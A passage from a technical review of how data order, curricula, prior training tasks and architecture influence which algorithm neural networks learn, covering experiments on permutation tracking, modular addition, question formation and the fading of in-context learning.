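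Learning speed may matter as much as complexity. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) models a one-layer network with separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing. Whichever circuit learns faster removes most of the loss, leaving the other little to learn from. This explains a diversity threshold without assuming a preference for simple solutions, though the paper doesn't rule out a role for capacity in other networks. One could compare the explanations by slowing only the memorizing circuit while keeping the data fixed. If speed sets the threshold, the network should then generalize with fewer tasks.

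## The order of training data

Two runs can train on the same examples, each equally often, but finish with different weights because the order differed. Each step changes the weights, so the gradient from each batch depends on the batches before it.

### Why the order of two steps matters

Suppose training takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients at the starting weights θ, and let η be the learning rate. The first step leads to θ − η·g_A, where B's gradient is no longer g_B. It is approximately g_B − η·H_B·g_A. Here H_B is the Hessian of B's loss, a matrix that describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. After both steps the weights are

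θ_AB ≈ θ − η·g_A − η·g_B + η²·H_B·g_A.

Swapping A and B changes only the last term, so

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²·(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B).

Let A be the earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and the right answer 5, and let B have inputs (1, 0) and the right answer 3. With a step size of 0.1, training from (0, 0) gives:

| Order | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 1) |
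| B, then A | (0.3, 0) | (0.77, 0.94) |

The difference is (−0.02, 0.06), exactly the value the formula gives. If the steps keep alternating, both orders approach (3, 1), the only solution that fits both examples. With a third weight, a line of solutions would fit both examples, but the gradients' directions would still be fixed, so every order would end at the same solution, the one nearest the start. Order can affect which perfect fit training reaches only if the gradients' directions depend on the weights, as they do in networks with several layers.

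Order does affect the result when the model trains on one example for a long stretch before switching to another. Training on A until it fits and then on B ends at (3, 2), which no longer fits A. The reverse order ends at (3.4, 0.8), which no longer fits B. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) works out this effect for quadratic losses in general.

The formula becomes less reliable as training continues. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) used it to predict which order of two datasets would give a language model the lower loss on a third. On instruction-following data, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time with one step per dataset and 73.1% with 20. In 1,020 trials with Llama models, accuracy was 81.5% at 20 steps and 65.3% at 50, against 50% for guessing. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) trained small image classifiers for several hundred steps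 per task. The formula was accurate to about 1% for a single small step. But the average size of its result over the first 20 steps of the second task had a rank correlation of between −0.06 and 0.69 with the final difference between the two orders. The formula explains why order matters, but it can't predict which algorithm a full run will learn.

### Three ways to change the order

Experiments on data order often change something else as well:

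| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffling a fixed set | The sequence of examples | The examples and how often each appears |
| Presenting easy examples first (a curriculum) | The sequence, and usually which examples are available at each stage | The task |
| Training on another task beforehand | The weights from which the main training starts | The main task and its data |

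An experiment isolates the effect of order only if it rearranges the same training data. A curriculum that starts with a small set and adds to it also changes the mix of data, because the model sees the early examples more often. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) avoids this problem in its tests of mathematical reasoning in language models by rearranging a fixed dataset and keeping the training budget constant. Training on another task first adds information that the main dataset may not contain, and its effect is closer to that of a special initialization.

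### Two algorithms for tracking a state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how reshuffling the training data and training on earlier tasks affect which named algorithm a network learns. Their networks read a sequence of actions, each rearranging three or five objects, and output the arrangement after every action. This is permutation composition, a useful model of tasks such as tracking the state of a game or program, because many of them can be rewritten as permutation problems.

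Take three objects that start in the order ABC, and four actions:

| Action | Resulting order | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two | BAC | Odd |
| Swap the last two | BCA | Even |
| Move the first to the end | CAB | Even |
| Swap the first and last | BAC | Odd |

An arrangement's parity is odd if reaching it from ABC takes an odd number of swaps, and even otherwise. Moving the first object to the end is equivalent to two swaps, so it doesn't change the parity.

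A transformer that applied the actions one at a time, as in the table, would need about as many layers as there are actions. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring actions instead. The first two actions together move the first object to the end, and the last two together swap the last two objects. Applying these two combined actions to ABC gives BCA and then BAC. Each round of combining doubles the number of actions covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 actions.

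The parity-associative algorithm first counts the odd actions. Three of the four actions are odd, so the final arrangement must be odd, which leaves ACB, BAC and CBA. A transformer can do this count in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. A second computation, which again combines neighbouring stretches, determines which of the three is correct. If it finds that B comes first, for example, the answer must be BAC.

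Both algorithms give the same answer for every sequence when carried out perfectly, so this is a mechanism tie. Li, Guo and Andreas fine-tuned language models on sequences of 100 actions and found evidence of both algorithms, but no evidence of step-by-step tracking.

### How the trained networks differ

In both kinds of network, linear probes can predict the arrangement for longer sequences at deeper layers. They can predict parity from an early layer in parity-associative networks, but only from the last layer or not at all in associative networks.

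To test causation, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first action of a sequence. At one layer, they then restored the original activations for every position up to a chosen point and checked whether the original answer returned. In associative networks, the number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, because information about the first action had already moved to later positions. Parity-associative networks behaved the same way when the changed action did not affect the final parity. When it flipped the parity, restoring part of the sequence at any layer past the early ones produced answers with the wrong parity, because the last position had already received the flipped parity.

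Probing and patching always classified a network as the same type. Parity-associative networks, unlike associative ones, also had attention heads that focused on odd actions. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that although each algorithm implies its signatures, finding them doesn't prove that a network uses that algorithm, since the actual computation may be more complicated.

The two types differ most on long sequences. All the networks are accurate up to some length and then fail abruptly. In associative networks, accuracy on the arrangement and on its parity falls below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative networks, parity stays accurate for longer than the full arrangement does, so the second computation fails first. Associative networks generally stay accurate on longer sequences, and tend to train faster and reach a lower loss.

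Copies of the same pretrained model learned different algorithms when trained on the same sequences shuffled into different orders. This is strong evidence that order matters, but it doesn't provide a way to steer which algorithm a model learns, because nobody knows in advance which order leads to which algorithm.

### Steering with an earlier task

To steer which algorithm networks learned, Li, Guo and Andreas trained them on something else before the permutation task. One version used documents made of the six permutations of three objects. Each document favoured certain permutations, as an article on one topic favours certain words, and the network had to predict the next permutation from those before it. In another version, the network predicted only the parity of the arrangement. A third version, the control, used random sequences of permutations, which contain nothing to learn.

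| Network | Training before the permutation task | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None, or ordinary text | About half of each |
| Pythia | None | Mostly parity-associative |
| Pythia | Ordinary text | Mostly associative |
| GPT-2 or Pythia | Topic documents | Always associative |
| GPT-2 or Pythia | Parity | Parity-associative |
| Pythia | Ordinary text, then parity | Parity-associative |
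| Control | Random permutations | Same shares as before |

Model size had little effect. The two architectures differ in how they encode position, whether attention and the per-position step run in parallel, and whether the input and output embeddings share weights. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

The control shows that extra training on the same symbols is not enough by itself. Training on a second set of topics also produced only associative networks, though it is unclear why topic documents have this effect. The most informative parity result is for pretrained Pythia, because the parity task reversed that model's usual tendency.

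The parity results have a weakness in how the networks were classified. Li, Guo and Andreas classified them after 10,000 steps, about 7% of the full training, by comparing how far parity and the full arrangement stayed accurate. This early comparison predicts the final algorithm in ordinary runs, but a network already trained on parity has a head start on it. Probing and patching at the end of training would be better evidence. The objection doesn't apply to the topic documents, which pushed networks the other way.

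Parity may be such a common intermediate step because it doesn't depend on the order of the actions. Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers on many kinds of composition in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* and found that, beyond a short initial stretch, the networks often track only this order-independent information. With four objects, knowing the parity leaves 12 of the 24 possible arrangements, and one network's accuracy stayed near one in twelve on longer sequences even after five million updates. The gradients that could have separated the remaining arrangements mostly cancelled when averaged over examples, but the experiments did not establish that this cancellation keeps the networks stuck. How training selects between partial and full tracking is still unknown.

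### A fixed order in modular addition

Ordinary training reshuffles the data for each epoch (pass through the data), so the small effects of order point in different directions and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of epochs. If the order never changes, the effects can add up in the same direction. Over 500 epochs, their sum can then reach 500 times the effect of a single epoch, compared with about 22 times with reshuffling.

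LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, tested this on addition modulo 9973. A two-layer transformer trained on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, in one of four orders:

| Order | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed, sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99 | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| Fixed, random | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| Reshuffled every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
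| Fixed, sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs (chance) |

The network trained on reshuffled pairs memorized them, but the one trained on pairs sorted by answer failed to do even that. A fixed order therefore doesn't always help.

The order also determined which frequencies the networks learned. In the first row, the first numbers in neighbouring groups of examples are 99 apart. A wave with frequency 101 repeats about every 98.7 numbers, so those first numbers sit at almost the same point on the wave. Frequency 101 was the strongest in the network's embeddings by epoch 3, followed later by 202, 404 and further doublings. It was also the strongest for all six seeds tested, although each seed used a different sample of pairs and one network stalled at 20–25% accuracy. The network with the fixed random order first settled on frequency 2205.

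The comparison with reshuffling is poor evidence that data order steers a model between algorithms, because performance differed so much (99.5% with a fixed order and 0.30% with reshuffling). The two fixed orders are a better comparison, because both networks reached 99.5% but used different frequencies, one of which the sorting rule predicts. But McCracken and colleagues would count both networks as versions of one algorithm, so the order may have affected only the details.

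The experiment covers only one task, which is unusually favourable because any fixed order of numbers modulo a prime contains some periodic pattern that the network can use. LeDoux ran the reshuffled baseline with only one seed. Changing the order also changed which examples shared a batch. In the sorted data, a batch of 256 contains only about eight or nine different first numbers, spaced 99 apart, so a single batch already contains the pattern. Keeping the batches intact and shuffling only their sequence would separate the effect of batch order from the effect of batch composition.

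Order mattered much less with more data. For addition modulo 97, with 26.5% of the pairs in the training set, networks generalized whether the order was sorted, random but fixed, or reshuffled. Averaged over five seeds, the fixed orders took 230 epochs and reshuffling took 253. With a tenth of the weight decay, the orders differed only in speed, with the sorted order taking 1,375 epochs, the fixed random order 1,206 and reshuffling 1,776.

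LeDoux also estimated that order accounts for 83–89% of the size of each epoch's average gradient. That share was similar for the orders that worked and those that failed, so it doesn't measure how much the order helps.

### Easy examples first

Curricula have a much weaker record in ordinary training. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They started with part of the training set and added the rest on one of 180 schedules, with the easiest examples first, the hardest first, or in random order. None of the three orders gave a statistically significant improvement over standard training. But easy-first training helped when they cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352, or when some labels were wrong.

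These results are compatible with LeDoux's. Wu and colleagues reshuffled the available examples within each stage, so the effects of a particular sequence could hardly build up. They also measured accuracy rather than mechanisms. Starting with the hardest examples did make networks learn difficult images sooner, so the order affected the course of training even where the final score didn't change.

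A curriculum on the permutation task had no clear effect on which algorithm the models learned either. Li, Guo and Andreas trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 actions of each sequence, then 25, 50 and 100, expecting parity to be less useful on short sequences. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. This was about the same split as before, but five runs are too few to reliably detect a moderate shift.

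Curricula have larger effects when several tasks compete. In one case from *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), training on two rules for number sequences at once failed to generalize to both within 1,200 epochs, but training on one rule before adding the other succeeded. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) places the curriculum inside each training sequence by putting examples of two subtasks before examples of the combined task. The number of examples of each task affected which task the network learned first and how well probes could find the subtasks' intermediate results.

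*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the mechanisms. Transformers were shown four strings of symbols with answers and had to infer whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a fifth string. The balanced schedule split the data equally between the two rules throughout training, while the imbalanced schedule began with 90% copy-last examples and steadily reduced that share to 50%. All 100 imbalanced runs, each with a different seed, reached high accuracy on new sequences, compared with only 22 of the 100 balanced runs.

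To compare networks that performed equally well, they kept only the successful ones and replaced the output of the second attention step with its average:

| Schedule | Copy-first accuracy afterwards | Copy-last accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |

Balanced networks needed that step for both rules, while imbalanced ones could copy the last symbol without it. Activation patching also suggested that the balanced networks used a shared pathway for the two rules and the imbalanced ones used partly separate pathways. As a result, when Bruijns and colleagues trained the networks to refuse one rule, the balanced networks started refusing the other as well.

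This is some of the best evidence that a training schedule can change which mechanism equally successful networks learn, but it doesn't test order alone, because copy-last made up about 70% of the imbalanced data over the whole of training. A second experiment kept the total amount of each kind of data about equal across schedules. Networks learned short profiles of people, some of which broke rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The share of rule-breaking sentences either rose from 5% to 80% or stayed at 40%. After further training on only rule-following sentences, both groups rarely broke the rules in free writing. On prompts designed to trigger a rule, networks from the rising schedule broke it less often and depended more on attention in the first layer. These differences are a matter of degree, and both experiments used small synthetic tasks.

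### Critical periods

If early data can determine which mechanism a model learns, steering has to happen early. The idea of a critical period in neural networks comes from a 2019 experiment by Achille and colleagues, in which networks first trained on blurred images never fully caught up, even after long training on sharp ones. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that this work found such periods early in training but gave no systematic way to tell when they end.

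The training recipe explains part of the effect. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced it with a learning rate that fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of degraded images, training on clean images began at about a twentieth of the original rate. Resetting the learning rate at that point recovered much of the lost accuracy. In a related experiment, where networks first trained on a small subset of clean images, the reset removed the accuracy loss entirely. A network can appear unable to recover because its learning rate is too small to move it away from its current solution.

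Early training data can also have lasting effects that don't show up in overall accuracy. When Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes early in training, the final networks confused those classes with others, although overall accuracy could remain high.

These experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show when a network settles on an algorithm. The length curriculum for permutations gives a better indication. After training on 25 actions, all five networks were perfect at that length, but only those that ended up with the associative algorithm, rather than the parity-associative one, could already handle 50. The two groups had probably diverged before they were trained on longer sequences, even though a test at the training length would not have distinguished them.

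## Architecture

A network can learn only algorithms that its architecture can carry out, and the architecture makes some of those easier to learn than others. Other training choices, such as the dataset, the order of the data, or the optimizer, can offset these differences in difficulty but can't extend what the network is able to express.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer passes its input through its layers once, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies this limit with finite automata. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. A simple example is an automaton that tracks parity. Its state is 1 if the bits so far contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

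For the string 10110100, the states after each bit are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A transformer that followed this procedure literally would need eight layers, one per bit. The associative algorithm, described earlier for permutations, combines neighbouring values instead, here writing 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

| Round | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 |
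| 3 | 0 |

Eight bits take three rounds, and 1,024 bits take only ten. Parity also has a one-layer solution, in which the attention step adds up the ones and the per-position step checks whether the total, here 4, is even.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut of logarithmic depth that combines neighbours in the same way. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers at any length. But some, such as the one that tracks even permutations of five objects, have no fixed-depth solution of practical width unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most theorists doubt.

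This limit applies to very long sequences. On sequences of 100 inputs, transformers with at most 16 layers exceeded 99% accuracy on all 19 automata that Liu and colleagues tried, including the one for five objects. Those figures come from the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable.

The parity networks probably counted the ones in each string. Their accuracy fell on strings with unusual numbers of ones, as it would if they had memorized which totals are even, while a recurrent network (an LSTM) remained perfectly accurate. Liu and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism, but they steered transformers toward the step-by-step solution by training them to write out intermediate states and to attend mainly to recent positions. Those transformers also handled longer strings.

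### One block used many times

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps without more weights. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to compose a sequence of permutations and give the result after each one. To identify the algorithm, they recorded the loop at which each answer stopped changing. If a network works step by step, the number of loops needed for the whole sequence should grow in proportion to its length, whereas if it combines neighbouring permutations, the number should grow with the logarithm of the length.

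The networks that learned to compose permutations of four objects worked from left to right, solving a fixed number of positions per loop. That number depended on how many loops they had in training:

| Loops for a sequence of n actions | Positions solved per loop (median) |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |
| About log₂ n + 3 | 2.00 |

The last row is the most informative because log₂ n + 3 loops would be enough to combine neighbours, yet the smallest networks still worked from left to right and ran out of loops. With 32 actions, they averaged 69% accuracy after eight loops and 97% after 16. Giving networks learned position information, which the parallel method would need, did not change the algorithm they learned.

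Zhang and colleagues also replaced the activations at one position partway through a run. This disrupted later positions that the network had not yet solved but did not affect those it had already solved, and the boundary between the two groups moved at the measured speed. This is good evidence that looped networks use a serial algorithm even though they could express a parallel one.

The evidence that looping changes which algorithm a model learns is weaker. Zhang and colleagues rely on Liu and colleagues for what ordinary transformers learn, but Liu and colleagues did not establish which shortcut their networks used. Li, Guo and Andreas found signs of the associative algorithm in ordinary transformers, but these were larger language models trained differently.

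### Two rules for forming a question

Researchers have studied architectural preferences most closely with English grammar. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to read a statement and either copy it or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. In both this task and a later version used by Qin and colleagues, two rules for forming questions fit the training data: moving the first auxiliary verb (Move-First) and moving the main one (Move-Main). The rules produce different questions when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in "The dog that can bark will sleep". Such statements appear in training only as sentences to copy.

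Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of this kind either, yet they learn Move-Main, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on sentence structure. The experiment tests whether any neural architecture has a similar preference.

McCoy and colleagues compared three recurrent units: a simple one (SRN) and two with gates that control what the network remembers (GRU and LSTM). In some networks, an attention step let the part that writes the output look back at the input, selecting words by position or by content. The table gives the share of new questions that began with the auxiliary Move-Main predicts, as a median over 100 seeds:

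| Unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

One cause of the gap between the GRU and the LSTM is a function that keeps the GRU's internal values between −1 and 1. With attention by position, removing that function lowered the GRU's score from 78% to 54%, and adding a similar one to the LSTM raised its score from 5% to 43%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unbounded values make it easier to count words and therefore to find the first auxiliary. Scores also varied with the random seed, from 17% to 90% for the SRN with attention by content.

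None of these networks had a general preference for sentence structure. On a second task, they had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where the verb should agree with "zebra" rather than the nearer "yaks". Every recurrent network that read the words in order and learned the task scored 5% or less.

Networks built around each sentence's grammatical tree did much better, with 99% on questions and 94% on tense. With trees that always branched to the right instead of the correct ones, they scored only 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU scored only 35% and 0% when brackets in its input marked the correct structure. The tree networks learned Move-First perfectly from data that required it, so their architecture favoured Move-Main without ruling out Move-First.

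### Longer training and a different objective

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a preference for sentence structure may require an architecture with that structure built in. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) then found that transformers strongly favoured rules based on word order. Later experiments revised both conclusions.

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for 300,000 steps, long after accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences had stopped improving. At the best depth, average accuracy on the new questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to somewhat below 90%. They tested networks with 2 to 10 layers. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but the shallowest and deepest networks rarely did. Earlier experiments had used one to three layers, or twelve. Depth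 had a similar effect on the parentheses task, where two-layer networks leaned toward Nested more than shallower or deeper ones.

Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate each transformer. The approximation was closest at the depth that generalized best. Weight size and attention sharpness did not identify that depth.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that the training objective mattered too. Murty and colleagues had trained their networks to predict every word of both the statement and the question, while Petty and Frank had trained theirs to predict only the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives, and only predicting every word gave consistently high accuracy on all the tasks. On English questions, its accuracy averaged about 76% over five seeds.

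The cleanest comparison keeps the same transformer and drops only the loss on the statement's words. On English questions, this version never exceeded 60% at any depth, width or number of heads tested, although it could match the full objective on some other tasks. All the objectives had 300,000 training steps on the question task, so longer training alone does not explain the full objective's success.

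When Ahuja and colleagues trained a GRU without trees to predict every word, it also learned Move-Main. The objective therefore caused much of what had looked like a limitation of recurrent networks. The original comparisons still show that architecture matters when the objective is the same. Ahuja and colleagues propose that sentence structure gives the simpler account of the data once a network has to model whole sentences, even though Move-First is the simpler rule for moving one word.

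A network can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it scored 30% on the new questions, and searched for attention heads to remove. One set of remaining heads scored 100% on those questions, and another scored 0% but still got every familiar sentence right. The researchers could find both kinds of subnetwork through most of training, but the same search found neither in untrained networks. After they added 10,000 examples that only Move-Main fits, they could no longer find a Move-First subnetwork. In a network that contains both, steering may amount to changing which circuit has more influence on the output.

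Li and colleagues trained 79 transformers on questions. An attention pattern that follows sentence structure predicted which rule a network learned, but disabling that pattern did not change the networks' behaviour on new questions.

Building in some structure can help even without supplying the correct trees. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) replaced some attention steps with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Stacks suit nested clauses because a network can set an unfinished clause aside and return to it. In one case, the network wrote the entire question correctly 32% of the time, whereas earlier networks without trees typically scored 0%. McCoy and colleagues' tree network had reached 69% on this stricter measure.

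### Different ways to look something up

Two recent comparisons show how different architectures retrieve information from their input. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", where the answer is 3, the value that followed the earlier C. They altered the first C, which made the networks fail, and then restored the original activations between the first and second layers at one position.

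In the transformer, restoring the position of the 3 returned the probability of the right answer to 100%, so the first layer had stored the key C alongside its value. In Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the sequence, the same change left the probability at about 5%. Restoring the position of the final C returned it to 90%, Mamba's original level, so Mamba had finished the lookup in its first layer.

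Mamba's method depends on a small component that mixes each item with the few before it. Without that component, Mamba failed on this task but still learned a harder version, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, by switching to a two-layer method like the transformer's.

Positional encoding, which gives a transformer information about word order, can shift the balance between mechanisms in larger models. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, gave models lists of objects in boxes and asked which box held a particular object. A model can find the answer by the object's place in the list or by what the entry contains. They patched in activations from a second prompt, which was designed so that each mechanism would lead to a different box.

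They define a positional ratio as the number of answers that follow place in the list divided by the number that follow content. Across 22 public models, the ratio was at least 0.59 in every model with the same standard encoding (RoPE) in all layers, and at most 0.53 in every model that varied the encoding between layers. These models also differ in size and training data. A better test used three models with 665 million weights and the same training settings:

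| Design | Ratio after main training | Ratio after training on longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer, all attention unrestricted | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| RoPE in every layer, half the layers limited to nearby words | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| As above, but no encoding in the unrestricted layers | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Removing the encoding reduced the ratio, but limiting attention did not. All three models already relied mostly on content, so this is a change in degree. Each design had only one training run, so the variation between seeds is unknown. The models' behaviour fits the lower ratio, since the third design did better than the first at finding several relevant items in a long text and worse at telling similar items apart.

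### Comparing architectures fairly

Changing an architecture usually changes other things that affect which algorithm a network learns. In the depth comparison by Murty and colleagues, all the networks had the same width, so a ten-layer network had five times as many weights in its layers as a two-layer one. Networks of every depth also trained for the same number of steps on a given task. A deep network that failed to learn Move-Main may have favoured the other rule or needed more training steps.

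Giving a shallow and a deep transformer the same number of weights can make their starting weights differ in size. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so six layers of width 512 have about 19 million. A two-layer network needs a width of about 887 to match that. If the starting weights have a typical size of 1/√d, a common choice, they are about 0.044 in the six-layer network and 0.034 in the two-layer one. Gatmiry and colleagues changed which sorting algorithm networks learned with adjustments of about this size, although they adjusted one layer relative to the other.

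Zhang and colleagues' looped networks show how much the choice of control can matter. They built 12-layer networks in which the layers shared one set of weights, shared two sets in turn, or had separate weights, and tested them on longer sequences than in training. Average accuracy over three seeds was:

| Sets of weights | Four objects, same width | Four objects, same number of weights | Five objects, same width | Five objects, same number of weights |
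|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| 12 | 26% | 15% | 15% | 5% |

The task with five objects uses only even rearrangements. Full sharing seems to do worse than separate weights when width is held constant, but better when the number of weights is held constant. Two sets of weights did better than one in every column, so the results favour some sharing over complete sharing. *Inside the Loop* (2026) uses a tougher control on a different permutation task, where looped networks succeed and networks with separate weights fail even with eight times as many weights.

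No single control removes every difference between architectures, so a fair comparison should match width in one experiment and number of weights in another. Each architecture also needs its own tuned learning rate, as in Arora and colleagues' experiments, and enough training for the rule it learns to stop changing. As with any test of steering, the comparison needs many seeds, equal performance on the training task, and a test that works the same way in both architectures. Gradient symmetricity does not meet this last condition when the attention rate changes.

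Architectures being compared should be trained on the same data. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) compares transformers with one and two attention blocks on identical random grammars. The second block helped with one family of grammars and made almost no difference with a sparser one, so testing on either family alone would have given a misleading answer about depth.

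Experiments that change one component at a time avoid many of these problems, unlike the comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia on state tracking. Removing RoPE from some layers doesn't change the number of weights, because RoPE has no trained weights. Bounding an LSTM's internal values doesn't add any either.

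## Whether the chosen algorithm survives further training and larger scale

A network that has learned the intended algorithm can still lose it with more training, and ordinary test accuracy won't show the change. Another algorithm may replace the intended one, the network may end up with a mixture of the two, or the intended algorithm's circuit may remain in the weights after the output stops depending on it.

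### In-context learning that fades

The best-documented case of one algorithm replacing another is on the character-labelling task, where a network can match the final image to earlier ones in the sequence (in-context learning) or recall a label from its weights. Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the same setup but trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared in their 12-layer transformers, peaked and then faded, although every training sequence contained the answer and the training loss kept falling. The shift from in-context learning to recall is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises first and learns a general algorithm later.

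More characters, wider networks and moderately skewed character frequencies made the decline in in-context learning slower or later. Depth had no consistent effect. A penalty on squared weights stopped the decline throughout the runs, but recall from the weights faded instead, and too strong a penalty brought the decline back. The penalty also helped when applied only to the per-position layers or only to the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This suggests that in-context learning declines because it competes with memorized labels, which earlier research locates mainly in the per-position layers. Each setting had only two seeds.

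### Strategies that compete and help each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller network with two attention layers in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They found that in-context learning was replaced by a strategy in which the network had memorized the final image's label but still had to find it in the sequence and copy it. When the label was missing, the network did barely better than chance.

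A test with swapped labels distinguishes this hybrid from in-context learning. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and Y always has label 25. The test sequence labels X as 25 and Y as 24, then shows X again. In-context learning predicts 25 and the hybrid predicts 24, although the two agree on every training sequence. The network mostly followed the context early in training and the memorized labels by the end. It contained both strategies from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

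The two strategies share the second layer, which copies a label to the output. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, their behaviour hardly changed. Fixing the first layer at a given checkpoint kept the balance between the strategies as it was at that checkpoint. During training, the first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one.

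Because of the shared layer, the rival strategy can help the desired one form. Networks trained on data that required in-context learning learned slowly, but they learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a network that had ended with the hybrid. Changing the training data to rule out the rival can therefore slow the desired strategy's formation. Timing also matters, because in-context learning never appeared in networks that had already fully learned the hybrid.

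The researchers capture the competition in a small mathematical model. In a version with single numbers, let a and d be the strengths of the first-layer parts that in-context learning and the hybrid need, and suppose the shared layer is already in place. The loss is

L = [(1 − a)² + μ]·(1 − d)² + α·a²·d².

Here α is the strength of the competition for the first layer, and μ is a small loss that in-context learning cannot remove. At a = 1 and d = 0, the network uses only in-context learning and its loss is μ. The slope of the loss with respect to d is −2μ, so d grows, and the last term then reduces a. With μ = α = 0.1, the network ends at a = 0 and d = 1, where the loss is zero. If μ is zero, the slope is also zero, and the network stays with whichever strategy formed first.

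In the real task, μ probably reflects the difficulty of matching two different drawings of the same character. In-context learning lasted when the matching image in the sequence was made identical to the final one, a change that left the hybrid just as useful. With identical images, in-context learning also did not decline in 12-layer networks, though the comparison runs at that size had not fully lost it either.

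### Forgetting on purpose

A model may keep using context for familiar words but lose the ability to do so for new ones. In "the gluck is wug", word order alone shows that "gluck" is a noun. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability by giving words random embeddings. In three training runs of BERT, a probe could identify the part of speech of such words early in training, but its accuracy fell to chance by the end. The language model Pythia-1.4B lost a similar ability. It became nearly perfect at completing "All X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are …" with familiar letters, but when X was an unseen token, its accuracy rose and then fell below chance.

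Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 hardly helped small networks keep their ability to handle new words. Active forgetting, an existing method, did preserve it. This method resets all the embeddings to random values at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps, so the network can't rely on anything stored in them. But the network also stopped memorizing common words, so Anand and colleagues stopped the resets partway through training. The resulting networks memorized common words and used context for rare and new ones, and the length of the reset phase roughly controlled the balance between the two.

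A gentler version of the method, used on a pretrained model, gives about 10% of the tokens random embeddings at each step and restores the originals afterwards. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning GPT-2 large (about 770 million weights) this way on encyclopedia text, accuracy with unseen tokens had risen from 2% to 92.7%, and accuracy with familiar letters had slipped from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy with unseen tokens well below chance. The method also makes random embeddings a familiar kind of input, so the gain may not come entirely from a change of strategy. The experiment also does not establish that the gain would survive further ordinary training.

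### Runs that keep switching rules

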